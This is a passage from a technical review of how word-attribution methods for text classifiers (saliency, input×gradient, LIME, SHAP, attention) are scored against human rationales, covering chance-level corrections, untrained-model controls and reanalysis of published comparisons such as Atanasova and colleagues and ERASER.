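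Rank-biased overlap compares the first word of two rankings, then the first two words, then the first three, and so on, with less weight on each further step. Jørgensen and colleagues set it so that about 86% of the weight falls on the first three ranks. They argue that a measure for word rankings should emphasise the top ranks and allow for annotators ranking only a few words. But they calculated ROC AUC against the highlighted passages and rank-biased overlap against the ranked words, so the reversal could come from the change in human marks as well as the change in measure.

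*Learning to Explain* (2026) compares a network trained directly on human rationales with thirteen other methods. The network has the best token-F1 on all three tasks, but its lead is smaller on ROC AUC. One plausible reason is that F1 depends on the cutoff between selected and unselected words, which the network can learn from human rationales, while ROC AUC depends only on how the words are ranked.

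Cut-offs also matter outside text. For explanations of medical image classifiers, *Unpacking the Evaluators* (2026) compares measures that use the full scores with versions that keep only the highest ones. On a set of synthetic 3D images, this change altered which kind of reference annotation two of the methods agreed with best. The top two references usually stayed much the same, so the cut-off mostly affected the order of references with similar agreement.

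### When the annotator marks one word

Changing the human marks can also reverse the result. If the annotator had marked only "delight", a reasonable justification for "positive", method A would rank the marked word first and method B would rank it second. AP would then be 1.0 for A and 0.5 for B, whereas B scored higher with the three-word rationale. Sullivan and colleagues' participants marked less than half as many words when they had to click each one instead of dragging, so a change in the annotation software could plausibly cause a reversal like this. Averaging over many texts won't remove the effect if the software consistently shifts the marks in the same direction.

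### What a random order scores

Random rankings of a short text also get a high AP, so an AP of 0.81 is less impressive than it sounds. Their expected AP depends on n, the number of words, and R, the number of marked words.

The word at rank i is a marked one with probability R/n. If it is, the other R − 1 marked words fall at random among the other n − 1 positions, so on average (i − 1)(R − 1)/(n − 1) of them are above rank i. The expected precision at a marked word in rank i is therefore

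[1 + (i − 1)(R − 1)/(n − 1)] / i.

Multiplying this by R/n, adding up all ranks and dividing by R gives

E[AP] = (1/n) Σᵢ [1/i + (1 − 1/i)(R − 1)/(n − 1)]

= (1/n)[Hₙ + ((R − 1)/(n − 1))(n − Hₙ)],

where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk (2025), in *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings*, prove a more general formula for rankings cut at k, which reduces to this one when k = n. Bestgen reached the same values by a different calculation, including 0.593 for two marked items out of five.

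For the example sentence, H₁₀ is 2.93 and the expected AP is

(1/10)[2.93 + (2/9)(10 − 2.93)] = 0.45.

If annotators mark 10 of 20 words, it is about 0.57.

Researchers often assume that chance level equals the share of marked words, which would be 0.30 and 0.50 in these cases. The true value is higher by

(n − R)(Hₙ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

Bestgen found that the gap is below 0.01 for lists of at least 600 items, so it hardly matters for full-length film reviews. It is large for sentences and tweets. In a 30-word post with seven marked words, chance is 0.31 instead of 0.23. The AUPRC of 0.239 that *Disagreeing Rationales* reports for one model on HateXplain may therefore be below chance rather than close to it.

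Because the formula isn't linear in n, it's best to compute chance for each text and then average. With half of the words marked, chance is 0.61 for a 10-word text and 0.55 for a 30-word text.

Manzhos and colleagues also derive the variance of random scores, which gives a standard deviation of 0.17 for the example sentence. The three marked words can occupy the ten ranks in 120 ways, of which six score at least as high as method A and three at least as high as method B. A random ranking would therefore match or beat A's score 5% of the time. Over 500 similar sentences, the standard deviation of a random MAP falls to about 0.008, so small differences from chance become detectable.

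Token-F1 has its own chance level. If k words are chosen at random, it is

2kR / (n(k + R)),

which in the example is 0.24 at k = 2 and 0.34 at k = 4. Selecting all ten words gives 0.46, which is better than method A at k = 2. ROC AUC is the exception, with a chance level of 0.5 for any number of marked words.

### Correcting for chance

A simple adjustment expresses a method's lead over chance as a share of the largest possible lead:

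corrected score = (MAP − chance) / (1 − chance).

The result is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Cohen's kappa, the measure that Chiang and Lee used, has the same form. In the example, the corrected scores are 0.65 for A and 0.76 for B.

The correction matters most when comparing datasets. DeYoung and colleagues report AUPRC for three sets of word scores from a BERT-based classifier and for random scores. The average AUPRC for random scores was 0.259 on Movie Reviews and 0.594 on CoS-E, where annotators marked a larger share of much shorter texts. The corrected columns below contain their figures adjusted with the formula.

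| Word scores | Movie Reviews, AUPRC | Movie Reviews, corrected | CoS-E, AUPRC | CoS-E, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.21 | 0.606 | 0.03 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.17 | 0.585 | −0.02 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.03 | 0.544 | −0.12 |

Only attention beats random scores on CoS-E, and only slightly. Without the correction, all three methods seem to agree with people much better on CoS-E. The classifier answered fewer than half of the CoS-E questions correctly, so it may not have learned much that an explanation could reveal.

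The correction can't change the order of methods on one dataset, because it subtracts the same number from each MAP and divides by the same number. The order can change if researchers correct each text separately and then average, because texts with a high chance level get more weight. Separate correction also fails for a text such as a tweet in which the annotator highlighted every word. Every ranking of that tweet's words has an AP of 1 and the chance level is also 1, so the formula divides zero by zero.

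A corrected score of 1 may also be out of reach, because annotators disagree with each other.

### The untrained-model control

A method can beat a random order without finding anything the classifier learned, because word scores can also reflect properties of the text or the network's design. For instance, adding up the scores of word pieces favours words that the model splits, such as "unloading". If annotators tend to mark long or unusual words, this summing could raise agreement even for a classifier that has learned nothing.

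The untrained-model control tests whether the overlap depends on what the network has learned. Researchers take a network with the same design but random weights, apply the same attribution method to the same texts, and compute MAP against the same human marks. Atanasova and colleagues did this with five randomly initialised networks for each design. In one case, saliency on the untrained networks scored 0.41, compared with 0.30 for random order.

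Any gain a method shows over this control must come from training, since everything else is the same. In a model like BERT, that could mean training on the task or earlier training on general text, because random weights erase both. A second control that keeps the pretrained weights and replaces only the final classification layer would help separate the two.

Neither control measures faithfulness, because a method might respond to what the classifier learned and still misjudge which words mattered most.

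### What to report

A comparison of methods should report token-F1 or IoU at several values of k, some below and some above the average rationale length. Reporting only one k can hide a reversal like the one between k = 2 and k = 4. The comparison should also list the chance level for each dataset and measure next to the uncorrected scores. The formulas above give the chance level exactly for AP and token-F1, so random runs are unnecessary for those measures. *Learning to Explain* takes its random baseline from a single run, which adds avoidable noise.

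Readers also need to know how much agreement scores vary between training runs, because retraining the same classifier from a different random starting point, or seed, can change which words it uses. Atanasova and colleagues therefore trained five classifiers for each setting and reported the standard deviation of MAP. Kamp and colleagues trained ten for their 2023 study but explained only the one whose word scores differed least from the others'. This avoids an unusual model but doesn't show how much the agreement scores would vary.

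The choice of test texts is the second source of variation. Researchers can estimate it with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws texts at random from the test set, with replacement, and recalculates the average each time. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* uses a bootstrap for its group averages. When two attribution methods explain the same texts, the bootstrap should use the difference between their scores on each text. This removes the variation they share because some texts are easy for both methods and others are hard for both.

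Finally, the methods should be ranked separately for each measure, since an average over measures would hide any disagreement. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) does something similar for the cut-off, plotting IoU for four methods over a range of k values and score thresholds on two datasets. Attention had the highest IoU under both ways of selecting words, and LIME had the lowest, especially at larger values of k. Attention's lead in that study therefore doesn't depend on a particular choice of k.

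## A controlled comparison of methods on three datasets

Before 2020, studies of attribution methods usually varied at most two of three things: the method, the dataset and the kind of network. Atanasova and colleagues varied all three and used MAP to score every result against the same human rationales. The networks they tested are small and old by current standards, so their scores are a historical reference point for later work.

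They used e-SNLI, Movie Reviews and the tweets, with test sets of 9,824 sentence pairs, 199 reviews and 2,748 tweets. On each dataset they trained three kinds of classifier: the standard BERT, with 110 million parameters; a convolutional network (CNN), which slides short windows over the text and keeps the strongest response to each pattern; and a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM), the type of network described earlier. They trained each one from five random seeds and averaged the results.

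For every text, the comparison used nine ways of computing word scores for the correct label. Occlusion, Shapley sampling and LIME each gave one set of scores. Saliency, input×gradient and guided backpropagation each gave two, one aggregated with the mean and one with the L2 norm.

The nine methods are not all independent. For the reasons given earlier, guided backpropagation with the L2 norm and both versions of saliency produce almost the same scores on BERT. The CNN does contain the ReLU units that guided backpropagation is meant to alter, but the results of guided backpropagation with the L2 norm still match saliency's almost exactly, so the alteration may not have taken effect there.

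### Agreement with people for BERT

The table gives MAP for BERT and, in brackets, the score corrected for chance. It leaves out saliency with the L2 norm, which is nearly identical to the mean version.

| Word scores | e-SNLI | Movie Reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input×gradient, L2 norm | 0.624 (0.47) | 0.193 (0.12) | 0.774 (0.47) |
| Guided backpropagation, L2 norm | 0.615 (0.45) | 0.189 (0.12) | 0.726 (0.36) |
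| Saliency, mean | 0.614 (0.45) | 0.187 (0.12) | 0.725 (0.36) |
| Occlusion | 0.537 (0.34) | 0.091 (0.01) | 0.710 (0.32) |
| Shapley sampling | 0.511 (0.30) | 0.168 (0.10) | 0.716 (0.33) |
| LIME | 0.465 (0.24) | 0.127 (0.05) | 0.745 (0.40) |
| Input×gradient, mean | 0.356 (0.08) | 0.118 (0.04) | 0.620 (0.11) |
| Guided backpropagation, mean | 0.340 (0.06) | 0.109 (0.03) | 0.589 (0.04) |
| Random order | 0.297 (0) | 0.079 (0) | 0.573 (0) |

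Input×gradient with the L2 norm scores highest on all three datasets. Its lead over saliency on Movie Reviews is about as large as the standard deviation between training runs (0.005), so it could be noise. On the tweets, the lead is 0.049, several times the standard deviation.

Guided backpropagation with the mean gets a score of 0.589 on the tweets. This is close to the best score on e-SNLI, but barely above the chance level of 0.573 for the tweets.

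Neutral tweets may explain part of that high chance level. In *Subsentence Extraction from Text Using Coverage-Based Deep Learning Language Models*, Lim, Sa and colleagues (2021) count 40.45% of the tweets in the same dataset as neutral. If annotators marked every neutral tweet in full, the best method would score about 0.62 on the other tweets and a random order would score about 0.28, almost the same as on e-SNLI. The corrected score would still be 0.47, because the fully marked tweets reduce the method's lead over chance and the largest possible lead by the same factor.

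On Movie Reviews, by contrast, even the best method covers only 12% of the distance from chance to perfect agreement. The study can't separate the several likely causes. One is the incomplete marking described earlier. Another is truncation, because BERT accepts at most 512 tokens and the average test review has 835. If the reference included marked words beyond the cut-off, no method applied to BERT could have found them. Truncation can't be the whole explanation, though, because the CNN and LSTM don't have this limit and their best results on the reviews are even lower (0.125 and 0.110).

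### Averaging changes more than the choice of method

On e-SNLI, replacing the L2 norm with the mean lowers the input×gradient score from 0.624 to 0.356. This drop of 0.268 is larger than the L2 version's 0.159 lead over LIME, which works in a completely different way. On the tweets, averaging lowers the score by 0.154, also more than the 0.064 gap between input×gradient and occlusion. On Movie Reviews, it lowers the score by 0.075, less than the 0.102 gap between the same two methods.

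The drop probably occurs because positive and negative components cancel out, as described earlier. Zaman and Belinkov found a similar drop with their own BERT models.

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested whether the L2 norm also describes the classifier better, without using human marks. They inserted artificial tokens into some of the training texts and let those tokens determine the label. In the simplest version, one token meant "positive" and another meant "negative". In harder versions, the label depended on two tokens together or on their order. The trained classifiers were nearly 100% accurate on new texts containing the tokens, while classifiers that had never seen the tokens in training scored 50%. The tokens must therefore have decided the output, so a good attribution method should rank them first.

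For BERT, the L2 norm of the gradient put 87% to 100% of the inserted tokens at the top, depending on the dataset and the type of rule. The mean of the gradient put 34% to 46% there, and the signed sum of input×gradient put 29% to 59%. Because the mean and the sum rank words identically, this is strong evidence that the averaged scores in the table are defective, at least for simple rules like these.

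The result doesn't hold for LSTMs. There, the signed sum of input×gradient found every single-token rule. In five of six harder tests, it also found more of the two inserted tokens than the L2 norm of the gradient, which usually found about one. But for the LSTM on e-SNLI, Atanasova and colleagues found that the mean version of input×gradient agrees with people far less than the L2 version (0.364 against 0.511). For this network, the version that agrees more with people may be worse at identifying the tokens the classifier uses. The comparison is indirect, since Bastings and colleagues didn't test the L2 norm of input×gradient and used different LSTMs.

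Multiplying by the embedding also affects the networks differently. Under the L2 norm, it raises BERT's agreement on the tweets from about 0.73 to 0.77 but lowers the CNN's from 0.815 to 0.774, possibly because the two networks use different word embeddings. If common words such as "the" have small embeddings in BERT, the multiplication lowers their rank regardless of what the classifier has learned. Comparing embedding sizes for marked and unmarked words would test this.

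### Occlusion, Shapley sampling and LIME change places

For BERT, the order of these three methods is different on every dataset:

- e-SNLI: occlusion (0.537), Shapley sampling (0.511), LIME (0.465).
- Movie Reviews: Shapley sampling (0.168), LIME (0.127), occlusion (0.091).
- Tweets: LIME (0.745), Shapley sampling (0.716), occlusion (0.710).

Only the order of Shapley sampling and occlusion on the tweets is within the variation between training runs.

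Occlusion's fall on Movie Reviews is plausibly due to its difficulty with repeated evidence, described earlier. Its score there, 0.091, is hardly better than the 0.084 it gets on a BERT with random weights. In e-SNLI, a contradiction can depend on a single word such as "empty-handed", which suits a method that removes one word at a time.

This can't be the full explanation, because the ranking of the methods also changes between networks on the same dataset. On the tweets, LIME ranks first for BERT and last for the CNN, while occlusion ranks first for the LSTM.

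LIME's settings may have contributed. Atanasova and colleagues report the computation each method needed. For BERT, LIME's figure is over 100 times higher on the tweets than on e-SNLI, although the tweets are shorter. On e-SNLI, LIME used less computation than occlusion, which needs only about one run of the classifier per word. If the figures are comparable, LIME had fewer altered copies to learn from than words to score.

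The rankings fit this suspicion fairly well. LIME is last of the three for BERT on e-SNLI and for the CNN on e-SNLI and the tweets, where it used about as much computation as occlusion or less. It is first for BERT on the tweets and for the CNN and LSTM on Movie Reviews, where it used at least 48 times as much as occlusion. The LSTM on e-SNLI is an exception, because LIME used little computation there and still came first. More copies can clearly help, since Bastings and colleagues found that LIME located more of the inserted tokens with 1,000 copies than with 100 in all nine of their BERT tests. On long film reviews with a rule about token order, its precision rose from 0.44 to 0.70.

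### Agreement before any training

Some of these scores look different next to the untrained-model control. The next table compares saliency (mean version) on trained networks and networks with random weights. F1 here measures how well the trained classifier predicts labels, averaged over the classes.

| Dataset and network | Classifier F1 | MAP, trained | MAP, untrained | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
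| e-SNLI, BERT | 0.892 | 0.614 | 0.255 | 0.297 |
| e-SNLI, CNN | 0.768 | 0.600 | 0.339 | 0.297 |
| e-SNLI, LSTM | 0.793 | 0.502 | 0.411 | 0.297 |
| Movie Reviews, BERT | 0.856 | 0.187 | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| Movie Reviews, CNN | 0.773 | 0.114 | 0.091 | 0.079 |
| Movie Reviews, LSTM | 0.567 | 0.108 | 0.106 | 0.079 |
| Tweets, BERT | 0.781 | 0.725 | 0.499 | 0.573 |
| Tweets, CNN | 0.730 | 0.816 | 0.593 | 0.573 |
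| Tweets, LSTM | 0.727 | 0.710 | 0.546 | 0.573 |

For the LSTM on Movie Reviews, training adds only 0.002 to the score. The trained model's 0.108 is slightly above chance, and the difference is too large to be explained by variation between training runs, which have a standard deviation of just 0.001. However, the control shows that almost all of this difference comes from the network's design and the texts. The classifier had also learned little. Its F1 of 0.567 isn't far above the 0.333 that a two-class classifier gets by always giving the same answer. The word scores explain the correct label, so many of them concern a label that the LSTM rejected.

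The e-SNLI result is more surprising because the LSTM classifies those pairs reasonably well. The margin over chance is 0.114 before training and 0.205 after, so more than half of the final margin is present before training.

Word position could explain this. An LSTM's output depends most directly on the words it processed last, so gradients may be larger near the ends of the text even with random weights. The human marks in e-SNLI are also unevenly spread, because Camburu and colleagues let annotators highlight only the hypothesis in neutral pairs, and the hypothesis normally comes second. A network that gives high scores to late words would therefore beat chance without any knowledge of language. The study didn't test this, but comparing the results with a ranking based only on position would be an easy check.

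Saliency on an untrained BERT scores below chance on e-SNLI and the tweets, so comparing the trained model with chance understates how much training adds. Training lowers agreement in one case, the LSTM with the mean version of input×gradient, which scores 0.601 on the tweets before training and 0.570 after.

### Better classifiers don't always agree more

Atanasova and colleagues write that the CNN and LSTM always have lower MAP than BERT, and take this as a sign that more accurate models agree better with people. Their results on the tweets contradict the first claim. Saliency has a MAP of 0.816 on the CNN, higher than any method has on BERT, although the CNN is the less accurate classifier. Shapley sampling and occlusion also agree with people better on the CNN than on BERT.

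They also note an exception on e-SNLI, where the LSTM is more accurate than the CNN but mostly agrees less with people. They attribute this to the LSTM's representations being less in line with human rationales. Another explanation fits the results equally well: gradients describe an LSTM less accurately than they describe a CNN. The tests with inserted tokens make this explanation credible, since the L2 norm of the gradient often missed one of the two tokens an LSTM relied on.

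### When agreement and faithfulness come apart

To measure faithfulness, the study hides the highest-scoring 10% of each text's tokens, then 20%, and so on up to 100%, and measures the classifier's F1 at each step. If the attribution method has found the words the classifier relies on, F1 falls quickly and the area under the F1 curve is small. The printed formula uses the drop in performance, which would make a larger area better, but lower scores count as better in the results, so the scores must be based on performance itself. On a scale of 0 to 100, the score is roughly the average F1 over all the steps.

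These are the two measures for the CNN on the tweets:

| Word scores | MAP (higher is better) | Faithfulness score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency, L2 norm | 0.815 | 35.67 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.789 | 64.72 |
| Input×gradient, L2 norm | 0.774 | 35.86 |
| Occlusion | 0.760 | 61.17 |
| LIME | 0.737 | 65.78 |
| Input×gradient, mean | 0.736 | 64.45 |
| Guided backpropagation, mean | 0.501 | 44.93 |
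| Random order | 0.573 | 56.45 |

Shapley sampling agrees with people more than input×gradient with the L2 norm does, but its faithfulness score is almost 29 points worse. In the faithfulness test, hiding random words hurts the classifier's performance more than hiding the words Shapley sampling ranks highest. Guided backpropagation with the mean, by contrast, agrees with people less than a random order does but scores better than a random order on faithfulness.

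The random faithfulness score needs some caution because the study gives only one per dataset for all three networks, although a CNN and a BERT with different accuracy should lose F1 at different rates. On e-SNLI, BERT's score for Shapley sampling equals the random score (56.05, with the same standard deviation of 0.71), which looks like a copying error. The contrast between Shapley sampling and input×gradient doesn't depend on the random score, because both methods were scored on the same CNN and the same tweets.

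Occlusion's faithfulness score is also worse than random, which is harder to accept at face value because hiding its top word should by definition do more damage than hiding almost any other single word. In this table, the two methods whose word scores can't be negative have better faithfulness scores than all five methods with signed scores. If the test had hidden the words in the wrong order for signed scores, starting with those that count against the label, F1 would stay high and the table would look much like this. The published numbers aren't enough to confirm that explanation. A difference between the mask in the test and the zero that occlusion uses might also contribute.

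Zaman and Belinkov point out a more general problem with the test. A classifier is not trained on texts full of masks, so its F1 can fall because the masked text differs from its training data rather than because important evidence is missing.

The two measures sometimes agree. For BERT on e-SNLI, the saliency variants and the L2 versions of the other gradient methods score best on both, with faithfulness scores of 37 to 38 against 56 for a random order. Among the other methods, LIME agrees with people less than occlusion does (0.465 against 0.537) but is more faithful (48 against 55), although its faithfulness varied widely between training runs. Atanasova and colleagues conclude that agreement with people and faithfulness are separate properties, and the results support this even if some of the faithfulness scores are wrong.

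### Whether gradient methods are best

Atanasova and colleagues conclude that gradient-based explanations are best for all three networks and all three datasets, based on the average of five properties, each rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The properties are agreement with people, faithfulness, how well the word scores predict the classifier's confidence, and two kinds of consistency. Both consistency measures test whether explanations are similar when the activity inside the network is similar. One compares two models on the same text, and the other compares one model on two texts.

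A gradient method has the highest average in seven of the nine combinations of network and dataset. LIME has the highest in the other two, BERT on e-SNLI and the CNN on the tweets, so the conclusion is too strong even by the study's own measure.

The average can also mislead someone choosing a method for its agreement with people. For BERT on e-SNLI, LIME has the highest average (0.809), partly because it has the highest consistency across models, but it agrees with people less than occlusion, Shapley sampling and saliency do.

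The average across the five properties also gives odd results. For BERT on Movie Reviews, random word scores get an average of 0.517, higher than four of the nine variants, including Shapley sampling (0.481) and occlusion (0.323). But Shapley sampling has more than twice the random MAP on those reviews. The average depends on how the researchers rescale each property and on their decision to weight all five equally, and there is no obvious reason why predicting confidence should count as much as faithfulness.

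"Gradient methods" is also too broad a category. Guided backpropagation and input×gradient do badly when researchers average their components, and for BERT these versions have the two lowest MAPs on e-SNLI and the tweets. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that, for these BERT classifiers, the size of the gradient agreed with human rationales at least as well as any other method, with or without multiplication by the embedding. The one exception was on the tweets, where LIME did better than the gradient alone but worse than input×gradient. Shapley sampling needed about 330 times as much computation as saliency on e-SNLI and scored 0.10 lower. The study didn't include attention or Integrated Gradients, so it doesn't show how they would compare.

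The comparison used the same 199 reviews for all five classifiers, so a gap that looks stable across seeds could still change with a different set of reviews. This matters most for the small differences on Movie Reviews.

The comparison also uses only one set of yes-or-no marks for each text. Without a second annotator's marks, it's unclear whether BERT's best corrected score of 0.47 on e-SNLI is far below what another careful person would score or fairly close to it.

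## Whether the ranking holds on other data, languages and models

For the BERT classifiers that Atanasova and colleagues tested in 2020, gradient size agreed with human rationales about as well as any other method. Other comparisons ranked attention, LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients or layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) first, sometimes on the same datasets. Some of this disagreement comes from the tasks and models, but a surprising amount seems to come from settings and probable mistakes.

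### Attention, gradients and LIME in ERASER

DeYoung and colleagues' ERASER benchmark puts seven datasets with human rationales into one format. Besides Movie Reviews, e-SNLI and CoS-E, it contains Evidence Inference (did a clinical trial find that a treatment changed an outcome?), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages), FEVER (does a source support or refute a claim?) and MultiRC (is this answer to a question about a passage correct?). The average document has 16 tokens in e-SNLI and 4,761 in Evidence Inference.

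The ERASER classifier passes the text through BERT and a BiLSTM. A final attention layer then gives each word one weight and uses the weights to average the words' representations. For Evidence Inference and BoolQ, whose documents were too long to run through BERT, the classifier uses GloVe, an older set of fixed word embeddings. "Attention" in ERASER means the weights of the final attention layer, just before the output. Most later studies use the weights of BERT's own attention heads, which are further from the output and harder to interpret.

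The table shows AUPRC for the three methods and for random word scores, averaged over ten runs.

| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.506 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| BoolQ | 0.525 | 0.072 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.417 | 0.385 | 0.280 | 0.259 |
| FEVER | 0.235 | 0.232 | 0.291 | 0.244 |
| MultiRC | 0.244 | 0.224 | 0.208 | 0.186 |
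| CoS-E | 0.606 | 0.585 | 0.544 | 0.594 |
| e-SNLI | 0.395 | 0.416 | 0.513 | 0.357 |

Attention comes first on five datasets, LIME on two and the gradient on none. However, attention's two largest leads, on Evidence Inference and BoolQ, are probably artefacts of tied weights. Its reported values there are 0.506 and 0.525. If attention gave every word in a document the same weight, software that joins the points of the precision-recall curve with straight lines would return similar values, about 0.51 and 0.54. In documents with thousands of words, the weights may be so small that many of them tie. Also, on Evidence Inference, removing the words with the most attention affected the classifier's confidence no more than removing random words.

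On CoS-E, attention scores only slightly better than a random order, so the evidence for ranking it above the gradient comes from Movie Reviews and MultiRC, where it leads by 0.032 and 0.020. DeYoung and colleagues don't report how much these scores vary between training runs.

In most of the ERASER datasets, including FEVER, people marked whole sentences as rationales. To score well on FEVER, a method must therefore rank even "the" in the evidence sentence above every content word in other sentences. A method that finds only the two or three decisive words in the right sentence gets little credit, which may be why attention and the gradient score slightly below random on FEVER.

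The e-SNLI result conflicts most directly with Atanasova and colleagues' finding. They found that saliency agreed with people much better than LIME did, whereas LIME leads the gradient by 0.513 to 0.416 in ERASER. One possible reason is that LIME seems to have had few altered copies to work with in their study. Another is that ERASER's classifier has an LSTM on top of BERT, and gradients can miss words an LSTM relies on. The difference may also come from how DeYoung and colleagues reduced each gradient to one score, which they don't describe. Corrected for chance, their gradient scores 0.09 on e-SNLI, close to the 0.08 that Atanasova and colleagues got by averaging the components of input×gradient.

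ERASER also gives a rough idea of how much room for improvement remains on e-SNLI. Individual annotators reached a kappa of 0.74 with the majority vote of three annotators, while the best method for BERT in the study by Atanasova and colleagues reached 0.47 after correction for chance. The comparison is loose because the measures differ and each annotator's own labels counted towards the majority vote.

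DeYoung and colleagues also removed the words each method ranked highest and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell. With BERT, removing LIME's words caused the largest drop of the three methods on all five datasets, and removing attention's words caused the smallest. However, attention agreed best with people on three of the five datasets. This test may favour LIME, because LIME calculates its scores from texts with words removed.

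### Winners in other comparisons

Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita (2025) applied six methods to five classifiers in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models*. One method was Grad-CAM, which weights the activity in a late layer of the network by its gradients. Jørgensen and colleagues used mBERT and XLM-R, two networks pretrained on many languages, in the comparison of SHAP and LIME described earlier.

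Mihaila and colleagues tested LIME-LLM against four other methods on SST-2, HateXplain and CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. *Learning to Explain*, also by George Mihaila, introduces ExpNet, the network trained directly on rationales, and compares it with twelve existing methods and random selection. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* compares four methods on HateXplain and on BullySent, a collection of abusive and harmless posts that mix Hindi and English.

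In the table, an asterisk marks a method that the study itself proposes. The figures for Mersha and colleagues are for the standard BERT.

| Study | Texts | Classifier | Methods | Measure | Highest | Second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jørgensen and colleagues | 250 film sentences, three languages | mBERT, XLM-R | SHAP, LIME | ROC AUC | SHAP 0.685 | LIME 0.660 |
| | | | | Rank-biased overlap | LIME 0.511 | SHAP 0.495 |
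| Mersha and colleagues | 100 film reviews | BERT | LIME, SHAP, LRP, input×gradient, Grad-CAM, attention | MAP with exact ranks | LIME 0.698 | SHAP 0.435 |
| | 100 tweets | BERT | Same six | MAP with exact ranks | LRP 0.599 | SHAP 0.573 |
| Mihaila and colleagues | 50 from SST-2 | BERT | LIME-LLM, LLiMe, LIME, Partition SHAP, Integrated Gradients | ROC AUC | LIME-LLM* 0.681 | Integrated Gradients 0.665 |
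| | | | | AUPRC | Integrated Gradients 0.483 | Partition SHAP 0.455 |
| | 50 from HateXplain | BERT | Same five | ROC AUC | LIME-LLM* 0.627 | Integrated Gradients 0.579 |
| | | | | AUPRC | Integrated Gradients 0.491 | LIME-LLM* 0.485 |
| | 50 from CoLA | BERT | Same five | ROC AUC | LIME-LLM* 0.598 | Partition SHAP 0.544 |
| | | | | AUPRC | LIME-LLM* 0.457 | Integrated Gradients 0.402 |
| *Learning to Explain* | 436 from SST-2 | BERT | ExpNet and twelve others | Token-F1 | ExpNet* 0.398 | GAE 0.350 |
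| | 752 from HateXplain | BERT | Same | Token-F1 | ExpNet* 0.473 | Grad-CAM 0.396 |
| | 161 from CoLA | BERT | Same | Token-F1 | ExpNet* 0.468 | Grad-CAM 0.356 |
| *Training-Time Explainability* | HateXplain | RoBERTa | Attention, Integrated Gradients, input×gradient, LIME | IoU; token-F1 | Attention 0.38; 0.60 | Integrated Gradients 0.28; 0.44 |
| | BullySent | XLM-R | Same four | IoU; token-F1 | LIME 0.27; 0.45 | Integrated Gradients 0.14; 0.23 |

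(GAE combines attention weights with their gradients.)

No existing method ranks first in every comparison. The new methods, ExpNet and LIME-LLM, rank first in seven of the nine rows in the two papers that propose them, but ExpNet was trained on human rationales, and Mihaila and colleagues used such rationales to refine LIME-LLM's prompt. Mersha and colleagues propose a new measure, and *Training-Time Explainability* proposes a training procedure that it combines with each of the four methods.

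### Settings that may decide the winner

The LIME results reported by Mihaila and colleagues look wrong. LIME's ROC AUC is 0.510 on SST-2, 0.336 on HateXplain and 0.255 on CoLA, while a random order would score 0.5. They blame the broken sentences that LIME creates by deleting words. Such sentences could make LIME's word scores noisy, but noise would move the ROC AUC towards 0.5, not far below it.

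A more likely cause is that LIME explained the wrong class. Every CoLA sentence in the test is ungrammatical, and every HateXplain post is hateful or offensive. If LIME scored the words for "acceptable" and "normal", the words that people marked would tend to come last. Half of the SST-2 sentences are positive and half are negative, so if LIME always explained "positive", it would rank the words sensibly for one half and in reverse for the other, and the average would be near 0.5.

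Reversing LIME's rankings would turn 0.255 into 0.745 and 0.336 into 0.664, both higher than LIME-LLM's scores. The published figures can't prove this explanation, but until someone checks it, LIME-LLM's reported gains of 34% to 135% over LIME are weak evidence that it is better.

LIME-LLM's lead over Integrated Gradients doesn't depend on those LIME scores, but it does depend on the language model that writes the replacement text. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, LIME-LLM scores 0.681 on SST-2 against 0.665 for Integrated Gradients, and 0.598 on CoLA against 0.540. The SST-2 gap of 0.016 means little with only fifty texts. With GPT-4.1, LIME-LLM scores 0.578 on both datasets, well behind Integrated Gradients on SST-2. It also falls behind on HateXplain, with 0.550 against 0.579.

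The origin of the human marks on SST-2 and CoLA is also uncertain. According to the main text of both papers by Mihaila, two people annotated the test sentences independently, but according to the appendices, two people verified rationales that a language model had generated. If the appendices are right, the scores partly measure agreement with a language model, which might favour a method that relies on one. The HateXplain marks come from people.

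The cut-off in *Learning to Explain* makes its CoLA comparison almost useless. The twelve existing methods select the 15 highest-scoring words, supposedly the average length of a CoLA rationale. Five of them have a recall of 1.000 and a precision of about 0.2, so they must be selecting nearly every word in sentences where people marked about a fifth. All twelve have a token-F1 between 0.32 and 0.36, and these small differences reveal little about how well the methods rank words.

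The study lists a random-baseline token-F1 of 0.387 for CoLA and 0.293 for HateXplain. The CoLA figure is too high, because selecting every word would give about 0.35 and random selection can't be expected to do better. The two figures are probably swapped. If so, only Grad-CAM, GAE and a variant of GAE beat random selection on HateXplain, partly because the random baseline selects more words there than the existing methods do.

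### Measures that favour different methods

On SST-2, with the same BERT classifier, texts and human rationales, LIME-LLM has the highest ROC AUC, but Integrated Gradients has the highest AUPRC, and Partition SHAP also beats LIME-LLM on AUPRC. Mihaila and colleagues suggest that Integrated Gradients gives high scores to single words such as "bad", while LIME-LLM spreads the scores over phrases. This would fit the results, because AUPRC depends more than ROC AUC on the top of the ranking.

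Mersha and colleagues use a measure they call MAP, which is much stricter than the usual one. Three machine-learning experts ranked the important words in each text, and a method gets credit for a word only if it gives the word exactly the same rank. In the paper's made-up example, the experts rank "fantastic", "fascinating", "absolutely", "delightful" and "movie" in that order, and the method swaps the last two. The method scores 0.6, although its ordinary average precision would be 1.

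By this standard, LIME's results are hard to believe. It scores 0.969 on film reviews with DeBERTa-xlarge, the largest model in the study. If the experts ranked five words per review, as in the example, even one mismatch in last place would lower a review's score by 0.2. LIME would then have to match the full human ranking on at least 84 of the 100 reviews. Two people would rarely agree that often on long reviews, and the paper doesn't report how well the experts agreed.

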